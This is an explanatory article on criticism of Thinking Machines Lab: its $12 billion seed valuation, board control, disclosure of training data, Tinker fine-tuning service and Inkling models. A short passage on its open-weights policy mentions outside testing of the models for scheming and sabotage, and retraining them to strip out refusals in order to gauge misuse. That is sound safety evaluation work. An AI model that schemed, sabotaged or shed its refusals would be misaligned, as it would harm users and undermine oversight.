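# Criticism of Thinking Machines Lab: its valuation, secrecy and delivery

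## What is Thinking Machines Lab, and why was its $12 billion valuation criticised?

Thinking Machines Lab is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that Mira Murati launched on 18 February 2025. She was previously chief technology officer of OpenAI, where she oversaw the development and release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Murati and Casado (2023) discussed this work in *Where We Go From Here*, on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that later led Murati's first funding round. She resigned from OpenAI in September 2024 and began raising money within a month, according to Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies.

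Five co-founders joined her, all of whom had worked at OpenAI. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, became chief scientist, and Barret Zoph, an OpenAI vice-president of research, became chief technology officer. Lilian Weng had been a vice-president working on safety, and Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz had worked on systems for large training runs. The lab had about 30 researchers at its launch, about 20 of them from OpenAI. According to Wikipedia's article *Thinking Machines Lab*, it is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profit.

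On its website, Thinking Machines Lab promised to make AI systems "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable". It complained that a few top labs hold most of the knowledge about training such systems, and that users struggle to adapt them to their needs. The usual way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen data or tasks to change how it behaves. The lab also wrote that it was building models "at the frontier of capabilities". A frontier lab is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the best capability then available, though there is no agreed threshold. In *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, Ghaffary (2026) counts the company among the "neolabs". These are young, research-led AI companies that raise money at very high valuations, mostly on their founders' reputations.

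### The first round

A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, and it usually raises a few million dollars. Murati sought more from the start, and her reported target kept growing. In October 2024 Reuters reported talks to raise more than $100 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab* (2025). By April 2025 the reported target was $1 billion, and Business Insider then cited anonymous sources who said that Murati had doubled it to $2 billion. The lab declined to comment on that report for Garfinkle's (2025) *Fortune* column, *The oxymoron of Mira Murati’s reported $2 billion seed round*. Days later, *A16z eyes leading mega round in former OpenAI CTO’s startup Thinking Machines* (Mathew, 2025) cited four unnamed sources who said that Andreessen Horowitz was in talks to lead the round.

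Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) cited unnamed people familiar with the deal, who said on 23 June that the lab had raised close to $2 billion at a valuation of $10 billion before the investment. They said the venture firms Accel and Conviction Partners had taken part. A spokesperson confirmed for TechCrunch's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab is worth $12B in seed round* that the round had closed on 14 July at a valuation of $12 billion. DealStreetAsia's *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b*, a wire story, relayed the lab's announcement, which named Nvidia, AMD, Cisco, ServiceNow and the trading firm Jane Street among the investors.

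TechCrunch took the two prices for a rise, and wrote that the valuation had apparently "shot up" within a month. It had not. The $10 billion was a pre-money valuation, the price of the company before the new investment. The $12 billion was the post-money valuation, which includes it:

$10 billion + $2 billion = $12 billion

$2 billion ÷ $12 billion = 1/6, or about 16.7 per cent

So the investors bought roughly one sixth of the company. If the $10 billion valuation had included the new money, their $2 billion would have bought a fifth. The confusion persisted, and several of the critics below attack a $10 billion valuation when they mean the same deal.

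Hinchliffe (2025), in *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible*, called Thinking Machines Lab's $2 billion round the largest seed round ever. Garfinkle's column, written before the round closed, allows a comparison. It cites data from the data company PitchBook on the largest seed deals, and its routine list of the week's financings shows how much very young companies more commonly raise.

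| Company | Round | Amount | How many times larger Murati's round was |
|---|---|---|---|
| illumicell AI | Pre-seed, April 2025 | $2 million | 1,000 |
| Addyi | Largest seed deal of 2015 | $50 million | 40 |
| Lila Sciences | Largest closed seed deal of 2025 by April | $200 million | 10 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Seed, 2024 | $1 billion | 2 |

Only the last of these is closely comparable. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and by April 2025 it had reportedly reached a valuation of $30 billion. UnHerd later put it at $32 billion, with no product. Thinking Machines Lab's $12 billion valuation was less than half that. The Decoder attributed both valuations to the founders' reputations. The comparison shows at most that Murati's investors paid the going rate for a famous OpenAI alumnus. It is poor evidence that the rate made sense, which is what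 the critics disputed, because Safe Superintelligence had no product either.

### What a venture valuation measures

A small group of investors paid $2 billion for a sixth of the company. The $12 billion valuation applies their price per share to all the shares, including the five sixths that the founders and staff kept. Nobody offered to buy the whole company for $12 billion.

This makes a valuation weaker evidence of a company's worth than the market value of a listed company, whose shares thousands of people trade every day and doubters can bet against. In a private round, doubters don't invest, and the keenest investors set the price. The new shares also tend to carry better terms than those held by founders and employees, because venture investors usually buy preferred stock, which entitles them to their money back first in a sale. If the seed investors in Thinking Machines Lab hold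 preferred stock, their shares are worth more than an employee's, and multiplying their price by the total number of shares overstates the company's value.

A valuation measures what informed investors would pay, on particular terms, for a share in a company's future. It does not measure sales, the quality of a model or the odds of success, and a higher valuation later does not settle whether the first was right. Contrary Research reported talks at a $50 billion valuation in November 2025, and The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put later talks at $40 billion or more, not counting the new investment. A completed round at either price would raise the paper value of the seed shares, but the early investors get cash only when somebody buys their shares.

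### Paying for a team without a product

In *The AI bubble is on the verge of bursting* (July 2025), a columnist for the telecoms trade publication Fierce Network reported having "literally laughed out loud" at the deal. The column said Thinking Machines had no product or revenue, only "45 overpaid hires" and investors afraid of missing out. ITWeb's *Will AI-flavoured startups turn sour?* (1 August 2025) was more measured. It granted that the staff were among the brightest people in the field, but still called a company with three dozen employees and nothing to sell "pure vapour".

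Nobody disputed that the lab had no revenue or products yet, as Soni wrote when reporting the round for Reuters. Murati told her own staff much the same. That summer Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered several of the lab's researchers large pay packages to join its new AI group, and all of them declined. Murati shared a flattering news report about this with her staff on Slack, the office messaging service, but warned them not to gloat, because the good press was a distraction and the company had not yet built a product. The Information reported the message, citing two anonymous people who had seen it, and their account fits everything else on record. Murati was telling staff to get on with the work, and she did not concede that the valuation was too high.

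She had already written on X on 15 July that the first product would arrive "in the next couple months" and would be useful to researchers and start-ups that develop custom models, as Entrepreneur reported. Tinker, a paid fine-tuning service, came out on 1 October, but some critics missed it. On 2 October, *This Is How the AI Bubble Will Pop*, by the journalist Derek Thompson (2025), listed the lab among the omens of a crash, saying it had released no product. He repeated the point on 15 October in *Why AI Is Not a Bubble* (Thompson, 2025), as part of a summary of the bubble case that he went on to question. The claim was out of date both times, though it had been correct when Fierce Network and ITWeb made it earlier.

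The investors thought they were buying mostly people. Levine (2025), in *The Perfect AI Startup*, a Bloomberg column, wrote that a big AI lab has two sources of value. One is the thing it is building, which loses a lot of money now and might make a fortune later. The other is its researchers, whom a lab has even without a product. Levine priced them at $10 million each at the very least, and much more for good ones.

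Excluding the $2 billion in cash, investors valued the rest of the lab at $10 billion, or about $222 million for each of the 45 hires Fierce Network reported. At Levine's minimum of $10 million each, the whole staff would be worth $450 million, less than a twentieth of that. Meta's offers were much higher. Contrary Research puts several of them above $200 million, and one, to Tulloch, at a reported $1.5 billion over several years. The market for talent can therefore account for the valuation only if nearly everyone on the payroll was worth what Meta would pay for the few it wanted most, which is unlikely. Pay offers also measure what researchers can earn, and shareholders do not own the researchers. So most of the $10 billion had to rest on Levine's other source of value, a product that did not exist.

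### Whether anything kept competitors out

Many good companies start without a product, so a more serious criticism is that the lab would have nothing to protect it from competitors once it had one. Fierce Network called the absence of a "competitive moat" the truly egregious part of the deal. A moat is anything that stops a rival from copying a business and taking its customers, such as a patent, a cost advantage or users who would find it hard to leave. Thompson wrote in October that the lab would not tell most investors what it was building or why it would differ from what "the zillions of other companies" in the field were making.

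Thompson overstated this a little, because the lab had announced a direction. It said that it would stress collaboration between people and AI over fully autonomous systems, and that its systems would be safer and more reliable than those of rivals and have more uses. But Fierce Network's objection still holds, because OpenAI or Google could adopt the same emphasis whenever it looked profitable.

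Hinchliffe, who welcomed the round, gave the most direct answer. The lab was entering the race years behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it needed $2 billion for computing power and talent to compete at all. On this view, the money is itself a kind of barrier, since few newcomers can raise it. Murati made a similar argument at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026. In remarks that appear in CEOInterviews' *Mira Murati on AI competition*, she called the fundraising "not any big accomplishment" and said that what mattered was how the lab used the money. She added that the lab was not a normal company and needed a lot of capital to have a claim to building frontier systems "that are differentiated".

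This justifies the size of the round but only weakly supports the $12 billion valuation. A company can need $2 billion and still be worth very little. The capital also keeps out small rivals, but the rivals that mattered in July 2025 were large companies with more capital.

Contrary Research, writing with hindsight, defends the valuation differently. It argues that the early valuation rested on the lab's potential role in defining how others train, audit and deploy their models. Tinker could become a standard layer that customers build on, as they did with Amazon's cloud, and that would give the lab its moat. The profile compares the bet to the British railway boom of the 1840s and the fibre-optic boom of the 1990s, in which investors paid for infrastructure long before it earned anything. Thompson uses the same precedents to predict that AI will rise, crash and then change the world. They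 are strange precedents for a defence, because the criticism of the $12 billion valuation was about investors' money, and many of the people who financed the railways and cables lost theirs even though the infrastructure proved useful.

### Fear of missing out

Fierce Network's remaining criticism was that investors bought in because they feared missing out. Outsiders cannot easily test that claim, but the market was certainly booming. Soni cites PitchBook figures showing that American start-up funding rose nearly 76 per cent in the first half of 2025, to $162.8 billion, with AI taking about 64 per cent of the deal value. But McKay, in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines*, reported that some funds passed because they learned too little from the pitch, and that the minimum investment was $50 million.

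Some investors also had a commercial reason to buy shares in the lab. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that AI companies use to train their models, and Thompson considers it a warning sign that both firms buy shares in their own customers. A chipmaker that expects part of its investment to return as orders can accept a price that a pension fund would refuse. Like fear of missing out, this motive makes the valuation a less reliable judgement of the lab.

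The investors said little in public. Representatives of the venture firms did not comment when Bloomberg asked in June 2025. Lightspeed, a venture firm that also bought seed shares, has a page on its website, *Thinking Machines*, that describes the lab's mission but doesn't mention the price. Others made the case for them. Garfinkle (2025), in *Mira Murati’s reported $2 billion ‘seed’ funding*, predicted that AI optimists would call $2 billion a drop in the bucket compared with the company's potential. Nick Wentz, in the newsletter *Forward Future*, named two ideas behind the round, the power law of venture returns and a "Big Tech put".

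The power law is the observation that a few investments earn most of a venture fund's profit, while the majority earn little or lose everything. An investor who believes this cares more about the size of the best possible result than about the most likely one. If the lab has a one in ten chance of becoming worth $120 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing, $12 billion is a fair price, ignoring the years of waiting and the later share sales that would shrink early investors' stakes. A valuation that high was not far-fetched, since Anthropic, another company founded by former OpenAI staff, raised money at $350 billion in January 2026, according to Contrary Research. By the same reasoning, a one in 29 chance of reaching $350 billion would justify the $12 billion price.

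Nobody can tell a one-in-29 chance from a one-in-300 chance, and if the chance is one in 300, the price is ten times too high. Garfinkle's "oxymoron" is based on the same arithmetic. Garfinkle argued in April that something so new has to become so big to satisfy expectations "and venture math". For the seed round to multiply its money by ten, the company would have to be worth $120 billion. Garfinkle added that sales and stock-market listings had mostly disappointed investors in recent years, and that very large seed rounds seemed "mildly cursed", citing Quibi, the failed video service that raised more than $1 billion before its launch. The column still ended with some hope for Murati. It was about the size of the round, as no valuation had yet come out.

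In finance, a put is a contract that lets its owner sell at a fixed price however far the market falls. Wentz uses "Big Tech put" more loosely, to mean the expectation that if the lab failed, a large company would buy it for its people or technology and the investors would recover something. With the usual kind of preferred stock, a sale at $2 billion, far below the $12 billion valuation, would return all their money. That would be about $44 million for each of the 45 employees, which was cheap by the standards of that summer.

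But no one had signed such a contract, and a large company can hire researchers without buying the firm that employs them. Meta approached more than a dozen of the lab's staff directly in August 2025. If they had all accepted, Meta would have paid them rather than the lab's shareholders, who would still have owned the company but lost those researchers.

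## Did the lab's secrecy contradict its promise of openness?

According to anonymous accounts, some of the funds Murati approached in 2025 learned almost nothing about what the lab would build. Yet the lab had promised from its first day to share its science. Critics who call it secretive tend to treat four separate matters as one: whether it publishes its research, whether it publishes the weights of its models (the learned numbers that make a model work), whether it discloses its business plans, and whether anyone besides Murati has a real say in running it. The lab made early promises about research and code, but it never promised to disclose its plans or share control, and it said nothing definite about weights until it had a model to release.

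### What the lab promised

Thinking Machines Lab wrote in its February 2025 launch statement, under the heading "Science is better when shared", that it planned to "frequently publish technical blog posts, papers, and code". It also offered to help outside researchers on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) by "sharing code, datasets, and model specs". A model spec is a written account of how a model should behave. Murati listed a culture of open science among three priorities in her own launch post, according to Contrary Research.

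Murati was more specific on 15 July 2025, in the X post that confirmed the seed round. VentureBeat's *Mira Murati says her startup Thinking Machines will release new product* reproduces the post in full. She wrote that the first product would "include a significant open source component" and that the lab would soon "share our best science". She also wrote that AI should "be distributed as widely and equitably as possible".

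VentureBeat noted that OpenAI had just delayed its own open-weight model, and thought the lab's "public commitment to openness" could win over developers waiting for that model. SiliconANGLE (2025) cautioned that the post did not necessarily mean a fully open-source model. SiliconANGLE was right about the wording, since neither the post nor the launch statement promises to release a model's weights. The statement mentions open-weights models once, in a list of the staff's previous work.

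### The pitch that some funds turned down

The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that several funds had declined to invest. One person told the newspaper that the pitch gave no information about a product or financial plans, and McKay wrote much the same. These accounts are anonymous, and the lab's spokesperson declined to comment on the round to Bloomberg that month. Thompson later complained that the lab kept most investors uninformed, which is consistent with these accounts, but he may have been relying on the same reports.

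A fund might understandably balk, because a manager who invests at least $50 million of other people's money without seeing a financial plan has little to measure the company against later. But Murati had not promised to show a business plan to everybody who asked, and a lab with so little to keep competitors out has more reason than most to stay quiet about its first product.

Thinking Machines Lab was secretive about its plans, but this did not break its promise of openness. The silence was also short, since Murati said in a post on 15 July who the product was for, and Tinker suits those users.

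### One vote that outweighs the rest

In the week of 2 May 2025, The Information reported that Murati's vote on the board would equal all the other directors' votes combined, plus one. It cited documents that potential investors had received. If there were four other directors with one vote each, Murati's vote would count as five, and she would win even if all of them opposed her. Appointing more directors would not change this, because her vote would grow with their number.

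Many founders keep control through shares that carry extra votes. Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals*, compared Murati's position with that of Mark Zuckerberg, who holds such shares in Meta, and judged that hers would be stronger. Those shares let a founder choose the directors, but each director normally has one vote, whereas Murati could also get her way in board votes.

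The founding team would also have special shares with 100 times the votes of standard ones. Founders holding only 1 per cent of the shares could outvote the owners of the other 99 per cent, by 100 votes to 99.

In a later column, The Information reported that Murati could block decisions such as accepting an offer for the company, firing executives and approving their pay. Lawyers told the reporter that this level of control was unprecedented. Nnamdi Okike, managing partner of the venture firm 645 Ventures, wrote to Garfinkle that it "invalidates the core function of the board", which is to act as a check on major decisions. Most boards can dismiss a chief executive who does badly, but under these terms the other directors could never outvote Murati.

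Three investors defended or explained the terms. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures told Garfinkle that investors gain board seats with each round of funding until they outnumber everyone else and control the company. Murati's extra votes would prevent that. The usual argument for founder control is that a founder whom investors cannot remove is free to pursue work that takes years to pay off. Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings said that such terms sometimes only put in writing the control a founder already has. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures thought investors could accept the terms because of what Wentz called the "Big Tech put", with Microsoft as the likely buyer.

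Butler's argument is flawed because a sale to Microsoft would need the board's approval, and Murati's vote would decide the matter. Investors who wanted their money back could not force her to sell. Stevens is right about companies that are doing well, but a board's power matters most when a company is in trouble. Sands makes the best case, although limiting the number of investors' board seats would have addressed the same worry while giving one person much less power.

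The documents date from before the round closed in July, so the signed terms may differ, and the lab declined to comment to Garfinkle. Later investors could also insist on ordinary terms if the company disappointed them. The lab never said that it would share control, and making AI widely available is different from sharing votes. But if the reported terms stand, its promises about research and weights depend heavily on one person, because the other directors could not outvote her if she changed her mind.

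### What the lab published

Thinking Machines Lab was slow to start publishing. Its research blog, *Connectionism*, opened on 10 September 2025, nearly seven months after the launch, with *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues. In a blog entry of the same title, the software developer Willison (2025) described the post as the lab's first public output.

The post explains why a language model can give different answers to identical prompts. A model writes by choosing one token after another, a token being a word or part of one. Users can tell it always to take the most probable token, which ought to produce the same answer every time, but in practice the answers still vary. The usual explanation starts from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result:

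(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Graphics chips do many sums at once, and engineers commonly assumed that language models gave varying answers to the same prompt because the sums finished in an unpredictable order. Horace He and colleagues showed that this was not the main cause. They repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, and the results were identical to the last digit.

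A server handles requests in batches, and its software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one person's answer can change with other users' traffic. Keeping the order of addition fixed for every batch size prevents this but slows processing somewhat. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers before the change and a single answer after it.

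Willison found the argument convincing. The lab also released its code, which he noted could make Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, give repeatable answers. Rivals could use all of this for free. The index of Thinking Machines Lab's *Connectionism* shows three more posts by 27 October, including one by Schulman and colleagues on LoRA, a low-compute method of fine-tuning. Four posts in seven weeks is frequent, and the lab has published more since. The lab kept its promise of openness about research, but after a long delay.

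The promised "open source component" was more modest. Tinker came with the Tinker Cookbook, a collection of open-source code for training models through the service. Anyone can read and change that code, but the service runs on the lab's computers, and the cookbook is most useful to the service's paying customers. This meets the wording of Murati's post if "significant" is read generously. Developers who had hoped for an open model had to wait until the following summer.

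### What open weights leave out

The lab released its first model with "the full weights available" on 15 July 2026, a year to the day after Murati's post, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model on light conditions, such as keeping the copyright notices. The uncompressed version needs at least eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, so few people can run it at home. Even so, the release went beyond what the lab promised in 2025.

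A user who has a model's weights can run it, retrain it and study its inner workings, but cannot tell from the weights which documents it was trained on. Nobody could rebuild Inkling without that data. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that every model carries its makers' assumptions and biases, and that open weights make those choices "inspectable and revisable". That is only partly true, because the choice of training data is among the most important of those choices, and the lab has described it only in outline.

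Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), a form for the European Union, leaves out much about its training data. The lab ticked boxes for more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The only large public dataset it named was Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. The form asks for the main websites that the lab's crawlers visited, but the lab described types of content and named no sites. It also confirmed obtaining private datasets from third parties but listed none.

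The form also includes a question about which AI models generated synthetic training data, and the lab answered only that it had used "internal models and third party models". Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* names one of them, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, graded the form C+ for both transparency and usefulness (AIAL, *Inkling*, 2026). It took off points mainly for general answers where the template encourages detail. Willison praised the licence but called the model card "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs" (*Inkling*, 2026). He found "almost nothing of interest" in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation*, a general statement that names no dataset.

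The lab's secrecy does not break any explicit promise in its launch statement, which offered datasets to help alignment research but did not promise to publish the training data. But it fits poorly with the lab's complaint in that statement that few labs know how to train advanced AI systems.

### Releasing a model in stages

After releasing its second model, Inkling-Small, the lab published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which amounts to a policy for deciding when to open a model. Opening a model is risky because a developer cannot take the weights back, and users can retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing harmful requests. While the model stays on the lab's own computers, the lab can monitor how people use it and cut off their access.

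The lab proposes to widen access in steps. A limited group might use the hosted model first, then the public, under monitoring. Hosted fine-tuning through Tinker would be an intermediate step, and releasing the weights would come last. The lab wants evidence of safety before each step, and says the stages are "not a fixed sequence" and need not end with the weights being available to download.

For the first Inkling models, the lab assessed whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI, for example, tested whether the models would help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research tested them for scheming and sabotage. The lab also retrained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, to see what a malicious user could do with them. It concluded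 that the models added no material risk.

Inkling 2 Small was the first clear test of the policy after the lab wrote it down. Thinking Machines Lab offered the model through Tinker with closed weights on 5 November 2026. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), it said it intended to release the weights under Apache 2.0 the following week, once outside safety testing was complete, and the weights came out about a week later. Inkling-Small had a similar wait in July, according to the lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). Inkling 2 Mini, the smallest model, can run on a laptop and had open weights from the start, according to the lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026).

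| Model | Announced | Weights released | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July 2026 | 15 July 2026 | None |
| Inkling-Small | 15 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 15 days |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | About a week later | About a week |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | None |

The lab made no general promise about weights, and it kept the specific ones it made for Inkling-Small and Inkling 2 Small. A sceptic could still object that it named the week of Inkling 2 Small's release before the outside testers had finished, which suggests that it expected them to find nothing serious. The closed stage also benefits the lab commercially, because customers who want to fine-tune the new model must use Tinker in the meantime. A week's head start is worth little, but the policy doesn't limit how long the closed stage can last, and a year would be worth a lot. The lab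 calls the policy a "high-level framework" and has promised a fuller one with criteria for access and conditions for stopping.

Axios pointed out in July that releasing one open model does not commit the lab to opening the next. It recalled that Murati was at OpenAI in 2019 when that company withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. OpenAI eventually released it but, as VentureBeat noted, then kept its main language models closed for years.

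Thinking Machines Lab's own test could lead to the same result. A model that trails those already available for download adds little risk, so it passes easily. If the lab builds a model well ahead of every open one, that comparison will no longer support releasing it, and under the reported terms Murati could overrule the rest of the board on the decision.

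## Do a fine-tuning service and the Inkling models make it a frontier lab?

At its launch in February 2025, Thinking Machines Lab wrote that it was building models at the frontier of capabilities. Its first product, Tinker, came out on 1 October 2025 and let users fine-tune models that other companies had built. The lab did not release a model of its own until July 2026.

"Frontier lab" has no agreed threshold, so people who argue over the label may have different achievements in mind. A company can train a large model from scratch, which is hard, without the result coming close to the best models. A lab can also publish research that the leading labs use without having a leading model itself. Thinking Machines Lab does much better on some of these measures than on others.

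### How Tinker works

Fine-tuning a large model normally takes a cluster of graphics chips and engineers to keep it running. With Tinker, the customer writes a short Python program that runs on an ordinary computer, and the lab runs the cluster. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists the tasks the lab takes over, such as scheduling jobs, assigning chips and saving progress.

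The customer's program controls the training with four main commands, which University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* explains to students. Suppose a law firm wants a model that sorts contracts by type:

1. `forward_backward` sends a batch of contracts with the right answers. The lab's computers run the model on them, measure its error, and work out how a small change to each trainable number would affect that error.
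2. `optim_step` uses those results to adjust the numbers slightly, so that the error should fall.
3. `sample` has the model produce an answer, so that the firm can check its progress.
4. `save_state` stores the result, and the firm can resume from there later.

The program repeats the first two commands many times in a training loop. The customer writes the loop and so decides which examples go into each batch, how large each adjustment is and when to test the model. The customer can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, the customer's program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to Thinking Machines Lab's documentation, the customer switches to a different base model by changing one line of code.

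### How LoRA lets customers share a model

Traditional fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights (SiliconANGLE, December 2025). Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids called weight matrices. Take one matrix, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns:

4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters

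LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices. B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns:

W′ = W + BA

The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added, but training changes only the numbers in B and A:

(4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072 parameters

That is 1/128 of the original, or about 0.8 per cent. The 16 is the "rank" in the method's name. The added matrices are together called an adapter. An adapter with a higher rank can learn more but takes more computation to train.

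The lab can keep one copy of W in its chips' memory and a separate B and A for each customer. When work arrives from several customers at once, the chips multiply all of it by the same W and then add each customer's correction. Fully fine-tuned models for 100 customers would need 100 versions of this matrix, or about 1.68 billion numbers. With LoRA, one W and 100 adapters come to about 30 million, which lets the lab rent out small shares of a very large model at affordable prices.

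An adapter that small can learn only a limited amount. In the lab's own research post on LoRA, Schulman and colleagues found that it matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the dataset was too large for the adapter. LoRA suits a law firm that wants to fine-tune a model on its contracts, but nobody would use it to build a frontier model from scratch.

### The case against Tinker

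When Tinker came out, its customers were adapting Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. Meta and Alibaba had paid for the enormous first stage of training, which gives a tuned model most of its ability. Sacra's *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure* later listed models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Moonshot AI on the service, but none from Thinking Machines Lab. LoRA came from researchers at Microsoft, who published it in 2021. Other companies already sold fine-tuning, and Sacra names OpenPipe as the closest comparison.

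The lab had raised $2 billion to build frontier models, but with Tinker it was selling a convenient way to fine-tune its competitors' models. However good the service was, it did not make the best available models more capable. Until the lab had a model of its own, Tinker depended on other developers continuing to publish theirs.

Sacra thinks Tinker works at a lower level than OpenPipe and looks more like managed training infrastructure for researchers than a tool for people who do not code. This is a fair answer to the point about rivals, but it supports the critics' larger objection that the lab had become an infrastructure company.

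Murati replied in *Wired* that Tinker opens frontier methods to more researchers. Few university groups can run reinforcement learning on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on their own, and Tinker lets others try. Groups at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley used it before the launch, as did Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to the University of Virginia module, students "never touch a GPU" but keep control of the training, which they would not have with a service that just takes their data and returns a model. VentureBeat thought this control would appeal to researchers and institutions frustrated by opaque tools.

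All this shows that Tinker was useful, which is compatible with the objection. Giving more people access to frontier methods is different from advancing the frontier, and in October 2025 the lab had not shown that it could do the latter. The objection was correct at that date, but it does not cover the models that came later.

### Models of its own

Inkling, which the lab released on 15 July 2026, has 975 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its specialised parts, so it uses about 41 billion parameters at a time. The lab trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to The Next Web (2026).

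Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling from scratch, as NeuronFeed reported. On the European Union's training-data form, the lab also marked the question about dependence on an earlier model as not applicable. Inkling is therefore not a modified Llama or Qwen, and the charge that the lab only adapts other companies' models no longer holds.

The lab trained partly on data generated by Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model that Axios named at the launch. Training on another model's answers is different from starting with its weights, because the new model still has to learn everything through its own training. But it lets the lab benefit cheaply from some of the other developer's work, and that is hard to reconcile with a claim to lead the field.

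The lab has since begun to use its own models as teachers. Inkling 2 Mini, which runs on a laptop, came out in November 2026. During training, the lab removed two-thirds of the model's experts and then retrained what was left on a trillion tokens from a larger internal Inkling model, according to *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026). For Inkling 2 Small, released two weeks earlier, the lab ran reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. On many of them, an AI grader judged the model's approach as well as whether its code worked. If a frontier lab is one that can train large general-purpose models itself, Thinking Machines Lab has qualified since July 2026.

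### How far behind the models are

The usual definition also requires models that are at or near the best available. The lab wrote that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", and recommended it as a base for customers to adapt. Willison took this as an admission that Inkling "is not a frontier model". His reading goes slightly further than the lab's statement, since a model can be near the frontier without being the strongest, and it would take measurements to establish how near Inkling is.

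The most convenient measure is the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Inkling scored 41 at its launch, the best result for an American open-weight model, according to NeuronFeed. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests with harder ones for version 5 of the index. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable, so Inkling 2 Small's score of 31 in November does not indicate a decline. On the new scale, Inkling-Small, which the lab considers comparable to Inkling, scores only 13. *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the newer model gained 18 points over Inkling-Small.

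The table gives each model's score on the index and its average cost per task. Some scores come from version 5 and others from version 5.0.1, a minor revision, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

| Model | Weights | Score | Cost per task | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Closed | 65 | $26.54 | 5.0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 58 | $10.04 | 5 |
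| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | Closed | 55 | $1.27 | 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Open | 46 | Not given | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Open | 32 | Not given | 5 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Open | 31 | $1.18 | 5.0.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort (Google) | Closed | 31 | $7.77 | 5.0.1 |
| Inkling-Small | Open | 13 | $0.20 | 5.0.1 |

Artificial Analysis gives its highest score to Claude Fable 5.2 (max), 34 points above Inkling 2 Small. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, scores 15 points above Inkling 2 Small.

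Price is a better argument for the lab, but a limited one. Claude Fable 5.2 costs about 22 times as much per task as Inkling 2 Small, and Gemini 3.8 Flash costs more than six times as much for the same score. But GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for nine cents more, so a customer who only wants good answers at a low price has little reason to choose Inkling 2 Small. The lab says it is after customers who want to download a model and retrain it, which they cannot do with GPT-6.1 Sol.

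The model's results are also uneven, which an average doesn't show. On FrontierCode 2.0, where a coding change counts only if a project's maintainer would accept it, Inkling 2 Small scores 25 per cent, against 46 per cent for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. In a test of writing faster code for graphics chips, Thinking Machines Lab reports that Inkling 2 Small solved an average of 54 of 69 problems, fairly close to the 63 solved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests whether a model can carry out scientific research tasks on a computer, the lab reports a score of 5.7 per cent, against 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

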